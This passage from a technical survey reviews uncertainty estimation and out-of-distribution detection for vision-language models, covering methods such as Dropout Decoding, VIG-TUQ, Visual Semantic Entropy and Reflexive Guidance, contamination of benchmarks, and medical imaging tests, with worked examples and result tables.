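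| Photograph | Model's text | Wrong answer | Invented object | OOD for a list of dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | "A malamute" | Yes | No | No |
| Husky without a ball | "A husky with a ball" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wolf | "A wolf" | No | No | Yes |
| Wolf | "A husky" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect error detector accepts the correctly named wolf, which an OOD detector for the breed app has to reject.

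### Reading visual tokens as words

Dropout Decoding measures uncertainty after the visual tokens enter the language model, whereas Seo and colleagues measured it inside the vision encoder. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *From Uncertainty to Trust* and presented it at NeurIPS 2025 as *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding*.

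A language model computes a hidden state h_i at every position, including those of the visual tokens. Its output layer W can turn that state into a distribution over the vocabulary, even though training never required the model to produce text there:

q_i = softmax(W h_i)

In one of the researchers' examples, a patch gives "Berlin" as a likely word, while others give common words such as "the". If q̄ is the average distribution over all N visual tokens, its entropy splits into two parts:

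H(q̄) = (1/N) Σ_i [ H(q_i) + KL(q_i ‖ q̄) ]

Fang and colleagues call the first part aleatoric and the second epistemic. In this invented example, an image has four visual tokens and the vocabulary has only two words.

| Patch | Probability of "snow" and "dog" | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three snow patches | 90%, 10% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| One husky patch | 10%, 90% | 0.33 | 0.79 |

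The husky gets by far the highest epistemic uncertainty, although the model recognises it just as clearly as the snow. Epistemic uncertainty usually refers to disagreement between versions of a model that receive the same input, as with dropout. Here one model produces the distributions from different patches, so disagreement only means that the patches show different things. An image filled with a single unfamiliar texture could have almost no epistemic uncertainty by this measure.

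Fang and colleagues' own example supports this reading, since its high values fall on informative patches such as the one for "Berlin". They argue that these patches are also where a misreading does the most damage, and mask them as follows:

1. The method rescales the epistemic values to run from 0 to 1 within the image.
2. It draws three random masks. The token with the lowest value has a 10% chance of being dropped in each, and the one with the highest has a chance of 40%, 60% or 80%.
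3. The model predicts the next word fragment once with each mask, and the majority decides. In a tie, the prediction with the fewest dropped tokens wins.

An optional extra pass first predicts the next fragment from the full image, then protects every visual token that has that fragment among its most likely words. This roughly doubles the computation.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented |
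|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.2% → 39.8% | 12.8% → 11.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 27.9% → 24.5% | 7.9% → 6.6% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 28.8% → 26.3% | 8.1% → 7.4% |

*Results on CHAIR, from ordinary decoding to Dropout Decoding.*

The improvements are consistent but small. For the share of faulty captions, they are about as large as the standard deviations, which are mostly one to three points. Fang and colleagues report that invented objects with InstructBLIP fell by about 16% relative to the second-best method, but that figure matches the comparison with ordinary decoding. Beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences at once, had already lowered the rate of invented objects to 6.9%, and the reduction relative to it is only about 4%.

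The main ablations vary the number of masks and the extra pass but not the rule for choosing tokens, so it remains unclear whether masking random tokens would work as well. Seo and colleagues' evidence had the same gap. As with their mask, rescaling the values within each image makes them unsuitable as an OOD score.

### Visual tokens without image content

Many visual tokens have little to do with the particular image. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compared the tokens entering the language model with one another and with the vectors of the words in its vocabulary. They found three groups:

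- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical in every image. Some have very long vectors in the vision encoder, and others attract a great deal of attention in the language model.
- **Dead tokens** are also much the same from image to image. They lie far from the word vectors and attract little attention.
- **Alive tokens**, about 60% of the total, carry the content specific to the image. A single one can encode an object's identity, colour and shape.

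Removing the sink tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B barely changed its average benchmark score, which was 52.8% compared with 52.7% before. Fan and colleagues report that the dead tokens are also unnecessary, so about 40% of the visual tokens contribute nothing to the answers.

Fan and colleagues averaged the long sink tokens within each image and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. This seems to contradict Darcet and colleagues, who could identify a bird species from one outlier token. But a similarity of 0.99 allows an angle of about 8 degrees, and a trained classifier might use that difference. The studies also examined different encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, so both findings could be right.

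The inactive tokens complicate any uncertainty measure that averages over the whole image. About 230 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens would be sink or dead tokens. If these also yield similar word distributions at the last layer, they shift Dropout Decoding's average towards their own distributions, which makes the alive tokens look more uncertain. Fan and colleagues did not test this.

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, call visual tokens "out-of-distribution" if they are far from the language space. They measure this distance by attention, so a visual token is far away if no text token in the second half of the prompt attends to it much. At a chosen layer of the language model, their method removes a fixed share of the most distant tokens.

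Whether a token counts as OOD in this sense depends on the question. If someone asks about the sky above a road, the tokens for a mattress on the asphalt may receive little attention and count as OOD. If the question is about the mattress, the same tokens probably count as familiar. The method could therefore discard the evidence that an OOD detector needs.

With Qwen-2.5-VL, pruning lowered the share of captions with an invented object by 8.0 percentage points, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by only 0.23 points. Shorter captions could produce this pattern. If 10% of mentioned objects are invented, independently of one another, a caption with five objects has a 41% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with four has a 34% chance. The 8-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the model perceives the image more accurately.

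### Weighting each word by the influence of the image

The simplest measure of uncertainty for an output token is the entropy H_t of the distribution from which the model chooses token t. A score for the whole answer can be the average or the maximum of H_t over its tokens. The average gives "the" the same weight as "husky", although only "husky" depends much on the image.

Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, weight the entropies to correct this. Their method, VIG-TUQ, measures the influence of the image on each fragment in two ways. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image. The other is the share of attention that goes to the visual tokens. The method divides each by its total over the answer, which gives the weights S_JSD and S_A, and then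 computes

score = Σ_t ( α_JSD S_JSD,t + α_A S_A,t ) H_t

where the two α values are settings. The table illustrates the calculation for the answer "It is a husky", using only the divergence and α_JSD = 1.

| | It | is | a | husky | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | | |
| Entropy, clear photograph | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Entropy, doubtful photograph | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

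The doubtful photograph scores about twice as high as the clear one with the plain average and five times as high with the weights.

Hoche and colleagues motivate the method with a picture of a blue orange. A model asked for its colour may confidently answer "orange" because oranges usually are. But their formula cannot correct this overconfidence. If the answer is a single token, its weight is the same however little the image influenced it, so the score is a constant times the entropy, which is low when the model is confident. In a longer answer, a word that the image did not influence gets a small weight, so even high uncertainty about it barely affects the score.

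The experiments covered seven models and four sets of visual questions, with another language model judging whether the answers were correct. The comparison includes two measures that require more computation because they sample several answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of fixed groups.

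| Measure | OKVQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 62.7% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 1.0 |
| VIG-TUQ | 65.3% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 63.1% | 1.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 66.4% | 64.9% | 65.2% | 63.2% | 4.7 |
| Kernel language entropy | 69.0% | 68.2% | 65.6% | 64.6% | 5.7 |

*AUROC for separating wrong from right answers, averaged over the models.*

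VIG-TUQ improves on token entropy by two to four points with little extra computation. Part of the gain comes from tuning its settings for each model and dataset. With one setting per model, VIG-TUQ still beat token entropy on every model, by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

A trained detector can use the output distributions more fully. In *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) train a small network to estimate, from each of the first ten output distributions, the probability p_t that the answer is reliable. Their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation, adds up the evidence:

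Λ = Σ_t log( p_t / (1 − p_t) )

The method accepts the answer if Λ is at least zero. The sum treats the fragments as independent evidence. Ten estimates of 60% combine to 98%, even if all ten reflect the same weak clue, so the total would be a poor estimate of probability even when the decision is right. Zollicoffer and colleagues report an AUROC 9.4 points above that of a classifier using only the first distribution. They tested deceptive, unsafe and mathematical questions on older open models such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The method needs labelled examples of reliable and unreliable answers.

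### Comparing answers to noisy copies of the image

Sampling several answers doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a model that repeatedly calls a bag a "pouch", so the semantic entropy is zero. When they changed the image slightly, the answers varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

Their method, also called Visual Semantic Entropy, makes ten copies of the image with faint random noise and samples one answer for each. It groups the answers by meaning and picks a typical answer p_k for each group. If w_k is the share of answers in group k and d is the distance in meaning, the uncertainty is

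U = Σ_{k≠l} w_k w_l d(p_k, p_l)

Six answers of "pouch", three of "bag" and one of "pocket" give U = 0.54 if all the distances are 1. If all ten answers call the object a "pouch", U is 0, even if their wording differs. The question stays fixed because rewording it changes the input far more than the noise does. On one dataset, paraphrases moved the combined image–question vector by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.012 for noise.

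| Questions and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 62.5% | 70.2% | 78.3% |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen3-VL | 58.1% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 50.7% | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| VILP, Gemma 3 | 52.8% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 53.7% | 72.8% | 82.6% |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 69.4% | 70.0% | 77.6% |

*AUROC for separating wrong from right answers.*

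A-OKVQA contains questions that require general knowledge. The other two sets contain images that contradict what a model would predict from language or memory, much like the blue orange, so they come closest to a test with unfamiliar images. Token entropy is close to chance on three of these four combinations. Even on these sets, Huy and colleagues measure whether the score separates wrong answers from right ones. VILP has two adversarial variants of each of its 300 easy images, so comparing the scores of the two groups would be a step towards an OOD test.

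They also used VILP to compare uncertainty in the input with uncertainty in the output. They projected the visual tokens onto the vocabulary, much as Dropout Decoding does, and averaged the entropies. Among adversarial images that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly, those with the lowest visual entropy also had low semantic entropy, so neither measure indicated a problem. Adding noise raised the semantic entropy.

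It is less certain that the noise reveals ambiguity in the relevant object. On A-OKVQA, AUROC was 79.1% when the researchers added noise only to objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 75.2% when they added it only elsewhere. Grouping answers the same way without any noise gave 71.1%. More than half of the improvement remains when those objects are left untouched, which suggests that the method also measures how unstable the model's answers are in general.

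### Which measure works best depends on the length of the answer

In autumn 2026, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues compared uncertainty measures that need no training, in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. They tested twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five benchmarks. One measure, P(true), is the probability that the model, when shown its own answer, judges it to be true.

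| Measure | Model passes | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Highest token entropy, τ = 1 | 2 | 75% | 64% | 57% |
| P(true) | 2 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 73% | 64% | 72% |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 76% | 68% | 74% |
| Measure chosen by length, plus abstention | 3 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

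*AUROC for separating wrong from right answers.*

Token entropy does well on short answers only if the temperature is high enough. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at τ = 1, they have 98% and 2% at τ = 0.1, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09. Developers often choose a low temperature for stable answers, so measuring entropy then needs a second pass at a higher temperature. In long answers, the entropy of a single word is a poor predictor of whether the whole answer is correct.

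The combined method in the last row uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It also repeats the question with "UNKNOWN" as an allowed answer and flags every case in which the model gives that answer.

P(true) improves with model size, from an average AUROC of 66% for models with 2 billion parameters to 75% for those with 26 billion or more, while kernel language entropy stayed at about 74%. Asking for a numerical confidence worked badly because 81% of the readable replies gave the highest possible value, whether or not the answer was right.

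Seifi and colleagues found that disturbing the input wasn't consistently better than sampling more answers. But they didn't test Visual Semantic Entropy, and their method with ten disturbed inputs changes the question as well as the image, which Huy and colleagues consider a mistake. VASE, which compares answers to clean and noisy images, was three to four points better than semantic entropy with five samples, so image noise may help in some designs.

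None of the measures was good enough to guarantee a low error rate. When at most 20% of the accepted answers were allowed to be wrong, the best single measure let the models answer 51% of the questions with short answers, 65% of those with one-sentence answers and 36% of those with long answers. A perfect ranking would have let them answer 78%, 86% and 70%. Many of the remaining errors are confident ones, like the husky in the first example.

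### Word position can pass for a visual signal

In autumn 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven detectors of invented objects on captions for 5,000 MS-COCO photographs (*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*). They added a baseline that uses only a word's position in the caption, because models tend to invent objects towards the end.

| Signal for each object word | Average AUROC over six models |
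|---|---|
| Entropy | 71.9% |
| How well image patches alone predict the word | 76.2% |
| Position in the caption | 79.7% |
| Attention to earlier words | 81.2% |
| Attention to the image | 81.3% |

An object word's position in the text does almost as well as the best detectors, without using the image. To test whether the detectors rely on position, researchers removed the sentences before an object word, or replaced them with uninformative text that kept the word in roughly the same place. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% of the resulting change in the image-attention score and 98% of the change in the other attention score.

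They also kept the captions but replaced the photographs with blank grey images. A detector that uses the image should then fail. Entropy and the patch-based signal fell to chance or below, while the two attention scores kept most of their performance. The attention scores may therefore be better at detecting invented objects in standard captions but still be worse evidence about the image.

The findings about position held for newer models and another photograph collection, Objects365. But when Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, it invented objects earlier, and both attention scores performed near chance. The signals were more reliable when the photographs changed than when the instructions did, probably because new photographs didn't alter the usual order of a caption.

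This is also a reason for caution about VIG-TUQ, which uses nearly the same attention to the image as one of its weights. As an answer grows, its earlier words take up more of the attention, so words near the start may get higher weights regardless of their content. The effect is probably small for answers of a few words.

The signals contain different information. A classifier trained on all seven detectors and the position reached an AUROC of 89%, six points higher than position alone. Entropy contributed, although it was weak by itself.

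### Asking whether the image fits a class list

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, tested text-generating models on OOD detection itself. The other methods in this section have different targets.

| Method or study | What the tests measure | Separates ID from OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout Decoding | Invented objects and general accuracy | Not tested |
| Pruning distant visual tokens | Invented objects, among other things | Not tested |
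| VIG-TUQ | Wrong answers | Not tested |
| Multi-Token Reliability Estimation | Wrong or unsafe answers | Not tested |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | Wrong answers, partly on misleading images | Not tested |
| Seifi and colleagues | Wrong answers | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Invented objects | Not tested |
| Reflexive Guidance | OOD detection | Tested |

Kim and colleagues gave each model an image, the names of 200 ImageNet classes and the option "none of these classes", and asked it to state a confidence for every option. They applied a softmax to these numbers and used the highest value among the 200 classes as the score. Because the model writes out its confidence, this method doesn't require access to token probabilities.

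| Model | Usable replies | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 23.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 33.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 49.0% | 73.7% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 100% | 74.1% |
| OpenCLIP, for comparison | 100% | 61.4% | 83.5% |

*Averages over near and far OOD images. FPR95 and AUROC cover only the usable replies.*

GPT-4o and Gemini did better than OpenCLIP, but the models could still be confidently wrong. InternVL2-26B labelled a photograph of an unlisted spider "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99. GPT-4o labelled an unlisted bird "lorikeet" with a confidence of 94.7, citing the bird's green feathers and colourful face.

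InternVL2-76B's FPR95 was 100% because nearly all its scores were at one extreme or the other. If a model gives 6% of the ID images a score of zero, accepting 95% of the ID images requires a threshold of zero, which also accepts every OOD image. On a smaller sample of the same benchmark, InternVL2-76B had an FPR95 of 44.5% with almost the same AUROC, so FPR95 is unreliable for scores like these.

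Reflexive Guidance first has the model look at the image and suggest 20 similar and 20 dissimilar class names. The model then classifies the image with these names added to the list as outside words. The method of Xu and colleagues instead proposes outside words for each known class before any test image arrives.

| Model | FPR95 | FPR at 90% of ID images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 73.1% → 10.3% | 73.1% → 10.2% | 63.1% → 93.2% |
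| InternVL2-76B | 44.5% → 64.4% | 44.5% → 8.9% | 75.3% → 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.3% → 25.7% | 15.6% → 4.0% | 89.9% → 94.6% |

*From the ordinary prompt to Reflexive Guidance, on 5% of the benchmark.*

These suggestions help more when they are based on the image. When GPT-4o proposed names from the class list alone, InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose only to 65.9%. With names suggested from the image, InternVL2-26B could correctly call a doughnut a "chocolate dipped donut" where it had previously chosen "bagel" from the list.

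The same precision causes the higher FPR95 of the two stronger models. Some ImageNet photographs have a doubtful label or show several objects, and a suggested name may fit them better than the official one. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels, not to the method, but a user who needs to accept 95% of known images will still accept more OOD images with these models. The breed app could have the same problem if the model suggested "sled dog" for a husky, since that name fits the image without making it OOD.

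The results also exclude unusable replies, which an app would have to handle. GPT-4o gave a usable reply for 79.6% of the images with Reflexive Guidance, down from 87.6% without it. Some unusable replies were refusals or statements that the model could not identify the image, and others were inconsistent, such as naming one class while giving another the highest confidence.

All these models date from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. More recent benchmark results don't necessarily help, because answering questions about OOD images accurately is not the same as detecting them. In *OODBench*, Lin and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL-7B was 78.7% accurate on one set of unusual objects, where guessing would give 50%. A model could answer every such question correctly and still fail to report that an object is missing from a user's class list.

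## How well do the detectors work outside the standard benchmarks?

Detectors that do well on the standard benchmark can fail badly elsewhere. In a test with photographs of the retina, MCM detected everyday pictures fairly well, with an AUROC of 76.4%, but reached only 42.4% on retinal images from a different kind of camera. Scores on the standard benchmark are also questionable because many of its "unknown" images show known classes. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs well.

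### Known classes among the unknown images

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD collections for ImageNet-1k. It counted the images that show any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, even in the background, and left out doubtful cases.

| OOD collection | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
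| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The standard test includes Places, Textures and iNaturalist. Some images in these datasets show things that belong to ImageNet classes. Some of this overlap comes from the labels. For example, Places has a category for hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay, although the researchers who selected the Places categories meant to exclude such cases. Other overlaps are accidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

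Because of this, even an ideal detector has a minimum error rate. If it accepts 95% of all images that show a known class, its FPR95 is about 57% on Places, 24% on Textures and 2% on iNaturalist. Even if SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues did not check, contained no known classes, the average over the four sets would be about 21%. CSP's average is 17.5%, and the best methods that learn from the test images are below 10%. These methods can only score that low by rejecting many images that do show a known class, so a lower FPR95 at this level no longer means that a detector is better at recognizing known classes.

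The strict definition matters because, without it, the benchmark can reward models for overlooking objects. Someone who wants to reject a desert road may not care that there is a pole beside it, even though "pole" is an ImageNet class. In one example, a vision transformer recognised the pole and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, rejected the image and was marked correct.

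Removing the contaminated images changed the results considerably. For one vision transformer on Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with the highest softmax probability as the score and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was the better detector, and contamination had made its lead look smaller than it was.

### What changes on clean images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO, a clean test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. With one vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance replaced ViM, another feature-based method, as the best detector on NINCO, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. Among models scored by their highest softmax probability, fine-tuned CLIP models had led on the older collections, but a ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, beat them on NINCO.

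CLIP did poorly when it had only the class names. The table compares it with models that learned from labelled ImageNet images.

| Model and score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size, MCM | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| CLIP, large size, MCM | 67.1% | 81.1% |
| CLIP, base size, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, class averages | 54.3% | 89.2% |
| CLIP, base size, fine-tuned on about 12,000 classes and then ImageNet-1k, class averages | 39.1% | 92.5% |
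| Vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 95.0% |

*Averages over the 64 classes of NINCO. "Class averages" means a score like MCM that compares the image with the average image feature of each class instead of its name.*

NINCO is harder than the standard test because many of its classes resemble an ImageNet class. Even the best model in the table failed to flag 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to classify as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

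OpenOOD's near-OOD results for ImageNet-1k combine NINCO with SSB-hard. Because SSB-hard is contaminated, even an ideal detector would have an average FPR95 of about 20% across the two datasets. The best result reported above was 52.9%, so contamination explains only part of the difficulty.

MCM did better on a set of simple synthetic images, such as entirely black, white or grey ones, which a failing camera might produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues say a detector fails such a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models, while scores based on cosine similarity did so on only seven. Even with a strong vision transformer, ViM accepted every white image.

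### Has CLIP already seen the unknown classes?

CLIP's training data almost certainly included most of the objects that the benchmark treats as out-of-distribution, since OpenAI searched for every common English word when it gathered the images. The benchmark therefore measures whether CLIP can distinguish between kinds of objects it was trained on. It reveals little about how a detector would handle an object that did not exist when OpenAI collected the data.

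CLIP's prior exposure to a concept should matter most for methods that use words from outside the label set. Adding "doughnut" can help keep a photograph of a doughnut from being matched to "bagel" only if CLIP has learned what a doughnut looks like. For a new kind of device, even adding the right word may not help, because CLIP may not associate it with the image.

The closest direct test concerns ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset on which many classifiers are pretrained before they learn ImageNet-1k. It overlaps with 55 of NINCO's 64 classes. The best detector, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had an FPR95 of 26.8% on the overlapping classes and 31.7% on the other nine, as one would expect if exposure to the classes helped. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found similar differences in several models that had never used ImageNet-21k, so the nine classes may differ in difficulty for other reasons. They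 saw no clear sign that exposure explains the advantage of pretraining.

OpenCLIP is better suited than CLIP to testing whether a detector's error rate depends on how often an OOD class appears in the training captions, because OpenCLIP's training data is public. Researchers could pick some OOD classes that are common in the captions and others that are rare, match the two groups for visual similarity to the known classes, and compare the error rates. CLIP would still need a separate test, because it was trained on different data.

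### Medical images

Ju, Zhou and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP-like models on three kinds of medical image. Each test has two known classes and three kinds of OOD image:

| | Retina | Chest | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | Normal, diabetic retinopathy | Normal, pneumonia | Benign, adenocarcinoma of the lung |
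| Semantic shift | Glaucoma, macular degeneration | COVID-19 pneumonia | Squamous cell carcinoma |
| Covariate shift | Ultra-wide-field photographs | CT instead of X-ray | Colon instead of lung |
| Far-OOD | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs |

An ultra-wide-field camera captures much more of the retina in one picture. A model trained on ordinary retinal photographs may misjudge the picture even if the disease is the same. A detector in this test should therefore reject the picture, whereas under the class-list definition it should accept it. MCM was built for the class-list definition, which partly explains its poor results on covariate shift.

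The results below are for the model that diagnosed best in each field. FLAIR and QuiltNet each specialise in one field, while UniMedCLIP is a general-purpose medical model.

| Model and score | Semantic shift | Covariate shift | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (retina), MCM | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| FLAIR, MCM with detailed prompts | 66.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| UniMedCLIP (chest), MCM | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
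| UniMedCLIP, MCM with detailed prompts | 71.1% | 82.5% | 35.1% |
| QuiltNet (tissue), MCM | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| QuiltNet, MCM with detailed prompts | 63.0% | 37.5% | 59.3% |

*AUROC. A chart in the same paper shows clearly different values for QuiltNet with MCM, so the tissue results are less certain than the others.*

MCM is close to chance on unfamiliar diseases in all three fields. Having only two class names is a likely reason. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities to the two names, the score becomes

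S_MCM = 1 / (1 + exp(−|s₁ − s₂| / τ))

With two classes, MCM ranks images only by the gap between the two similarities, whatever the temperature. For retinal images, this gap measures how much more an image resembles one diagnosis than the other. An ultra-wide-field photograph of advanced disease can have a wider gap than an ordinary photograph of a mild case, in which case MCM scores it as more in-distribution. Using the highest similarity without the softmax did not help, giving an AUROC of 42.8% on these images. GL-MCM, which adds region scores, gave 43.5%.

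Specialised training also made models worse at detecting unrelated images. Ordinary CLIP could not diagnose the retinal images at all, but it separated them from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 99.8%. The specialised model, FLAIR, diagnosed the retinal images with an AUROC of 94.3% but was much worse at detecting non-medical photographs. A clinic could use a general model to filter out such photographs and a specialised one for diagnosis, though Ju and colleagues did not test this combination.

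ChatGPT-4o wrote the detailed prompts, which describe each class at several levels, including the organ, the type of image and the visible signs of disease. One prompt for diabetic retinopathy mentions tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The prompts greatly improved FLAIR but made UniMedCLIP worse on ImageNet photographs, where its AUROC was 13.3% with only one level of description.

### What an AUROC below 50% means

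An AUROC of 42.4% means that, for a randomly drawn pair of one known and one OOD image, the detector scores the OOD image as more likely to be known 57.6% of the time. With about 300 known and 200 ultra-wide-field images, chance would usually move the AUROC only two or three points from 50%, so the detector's ranking is probably reversed rather than random.

A reversed score still contains information. Someone who knew that only ultra-wide-field images would arrive could flip the score and get 57.6%. Flipping UniMedCLIP's 13.3% would give 86.7%. According to Ju and colleagues, some medical models assign nearly all natural photographs to one class with high confidence, which would explain a value as low as 13.3%.

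In practice, nobody knows in advance which shift will occur. Reversing FLAIR's score would reduce its AUROC on ImageNet photographs from 76.4% to 23.6%. The shifts need different corrections, so an average over all of them would hide the problem.

### Joining lesion detail with the whole image

A small lesion can be lost in a feature of the whole image, while a close-up lacks context. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with HVL, a method that combines three image scales. The detailed prompts above add levels of text instead.

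1. CLIP encodes the whole image, four enlarged quarters of it, and 16 still smaller pieces. This takes 21 passes through the encoder.
2. Each piece receives information from the larger piece that contains it. If u is the vector of a quarter and u₀ that of the whole image, the new vector is u + cos(u, u₀) u₀. The smaller pieces then receive information from their quarter in the same way.
3. At each of the two finer scales, the method ignores pieces whose class probabilities have above-average entropy, because these probably show healthy tissue.
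4. It averages the class probabilities over the three scales and uses the highest average as the score.

HVL's training also differs from that of LoCoOp, which uses background regions as stand-ins for unfamiliar objects. Healthy skin looks nothing like an unknown skin disease, so HVL instead looks for a small piece with high entropy inside a quarter with low entropy. Such a piece probably lies at the edge of a lesion, where the tissue resembles the disease without clearly showing it. Training makes the model uncertain about these pieces.

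| Method | Colorectal tissue | Four skin lesions | 40 skin diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 54.4% / 85.6% | 69.0% / 83.2% | 85.0% / 68.0% |
| ViM, images only | 54.3% / 88.2% | 65.1% / 84.2% | 77.2% / 70.7% |
| HVL | 37.6% / 91.0% | 56.1% / 85.8% | 74.5% / 73.3% |

*FPR95 / AUROC.*

HVL was best on all three, and removing either the exchange between scales or the lesion-edge examples made it worse. ViM, which uses no text, beat the four earlier vision-language methods on average, so class names alone give little advantage here. HVL also needs labelled training images. With 40 skin diseases as the known classes, it accepted about three quarters of the images of other diseases as known.

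### Learning what normal looks like during use

Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, repeated the retinal test with a method that needs no labelled images. They noticed that ultra-wide-field images get nearly the same MCM scores as ordinary ones but occupy a different part of the embedding space. PROTON therefore compares each new image with earlier test images:

1. If the highest class probability is at least 0.7, the method stores the image's vector under that class. It keeps the latest 100 per class.
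2. The average of the stored vectors, scaled to length 1, is the class prototype μ_c.
3. Once every class has five stored images, the method computes the distance from the new image's vector e to the nearest prototype, S_proto = 1 − max_c e · μ_c.
4. It combines this distance with the negative of the MCM score, so a higher result means a less familiar image:

S = −α S_MCM + (1 − α) S_proto

The weight α varies between 0.3 and 0.7 and falls when the MCM scores in the stream vary more.

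| Shift | MCM | PROTON |
|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 90.1% / 53.9% | 79.0% / 62.7% |
| Ultra-wide-field photographs | 94.6% / 42.4% | 69.3% / 66.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% / 76.4% | 41.7% / 84.5% |

*FPR95 / AUROC.*

PROTON improved on MCM for every shift, but it still accepted more than two thirds of the ultra-wide-field images. The detailed prompts of Ju and colleagues did much better on these images, with an AUROC of 87.7%, and combining the two methods raised it to 88.4%. For covariate shift, tested on images from other collections, PROTON raised AUROC from about 45% to 90.4% on chest images and 84.2% on tissue images.

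The explanation for the changing weight is less convincing than the results. Das and colleagues write that covariate-shifted images make the MCM scores vary more, which shifts the weight towards the prototypes. But if these images have nearly the same MCM scores as ordinary ones, they should hardly change the variance. The changing weight raised AUROC by 4.8 points over a fixed α of 0.5, but a lower fixed weight might have done the same.

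The 0.7 limit, which is meant to keep OOD images out of the prototypes, has a similar problem: ultra-wide-field images often get confident predictions and can pass it. AUROC on these images fell from 67.4% when 90% of the stream were known images to 58.5% at 30% and 50.9% at 10%, as one would expect if OOD images were entering the prototypes.

### Accepting the background without the object

A detector can accept an image because of its background alone. The breed app, for example, might accept a photo of a snowy field with no husky in it. *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, Xiang and Liang, 2025) tests this with ImageNet-Bg, a set of 48,285 ImageNet photographs with the main object removed. One model located the object and another filled the gap with plausible background.

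Most of the methods that train on labelled images did worse on this test than plain MCM and GL-MCM, although they do better on the standard benchmark. They probably learned during training to use the typical background of each class as a cue.

Some of the test images look unnatural, and others still show part of the removed object. Xu and colleagues therefore made a cleaner set of 24,863 images, but they used CLIP's responses to choose them. This also removed some good images that CLIP was likely to mistake for a known class, which makes the cleaner set too easy. ImageNet also has classes for scenes such as seashores, so an image can still show a known class after a boat is removed from it.

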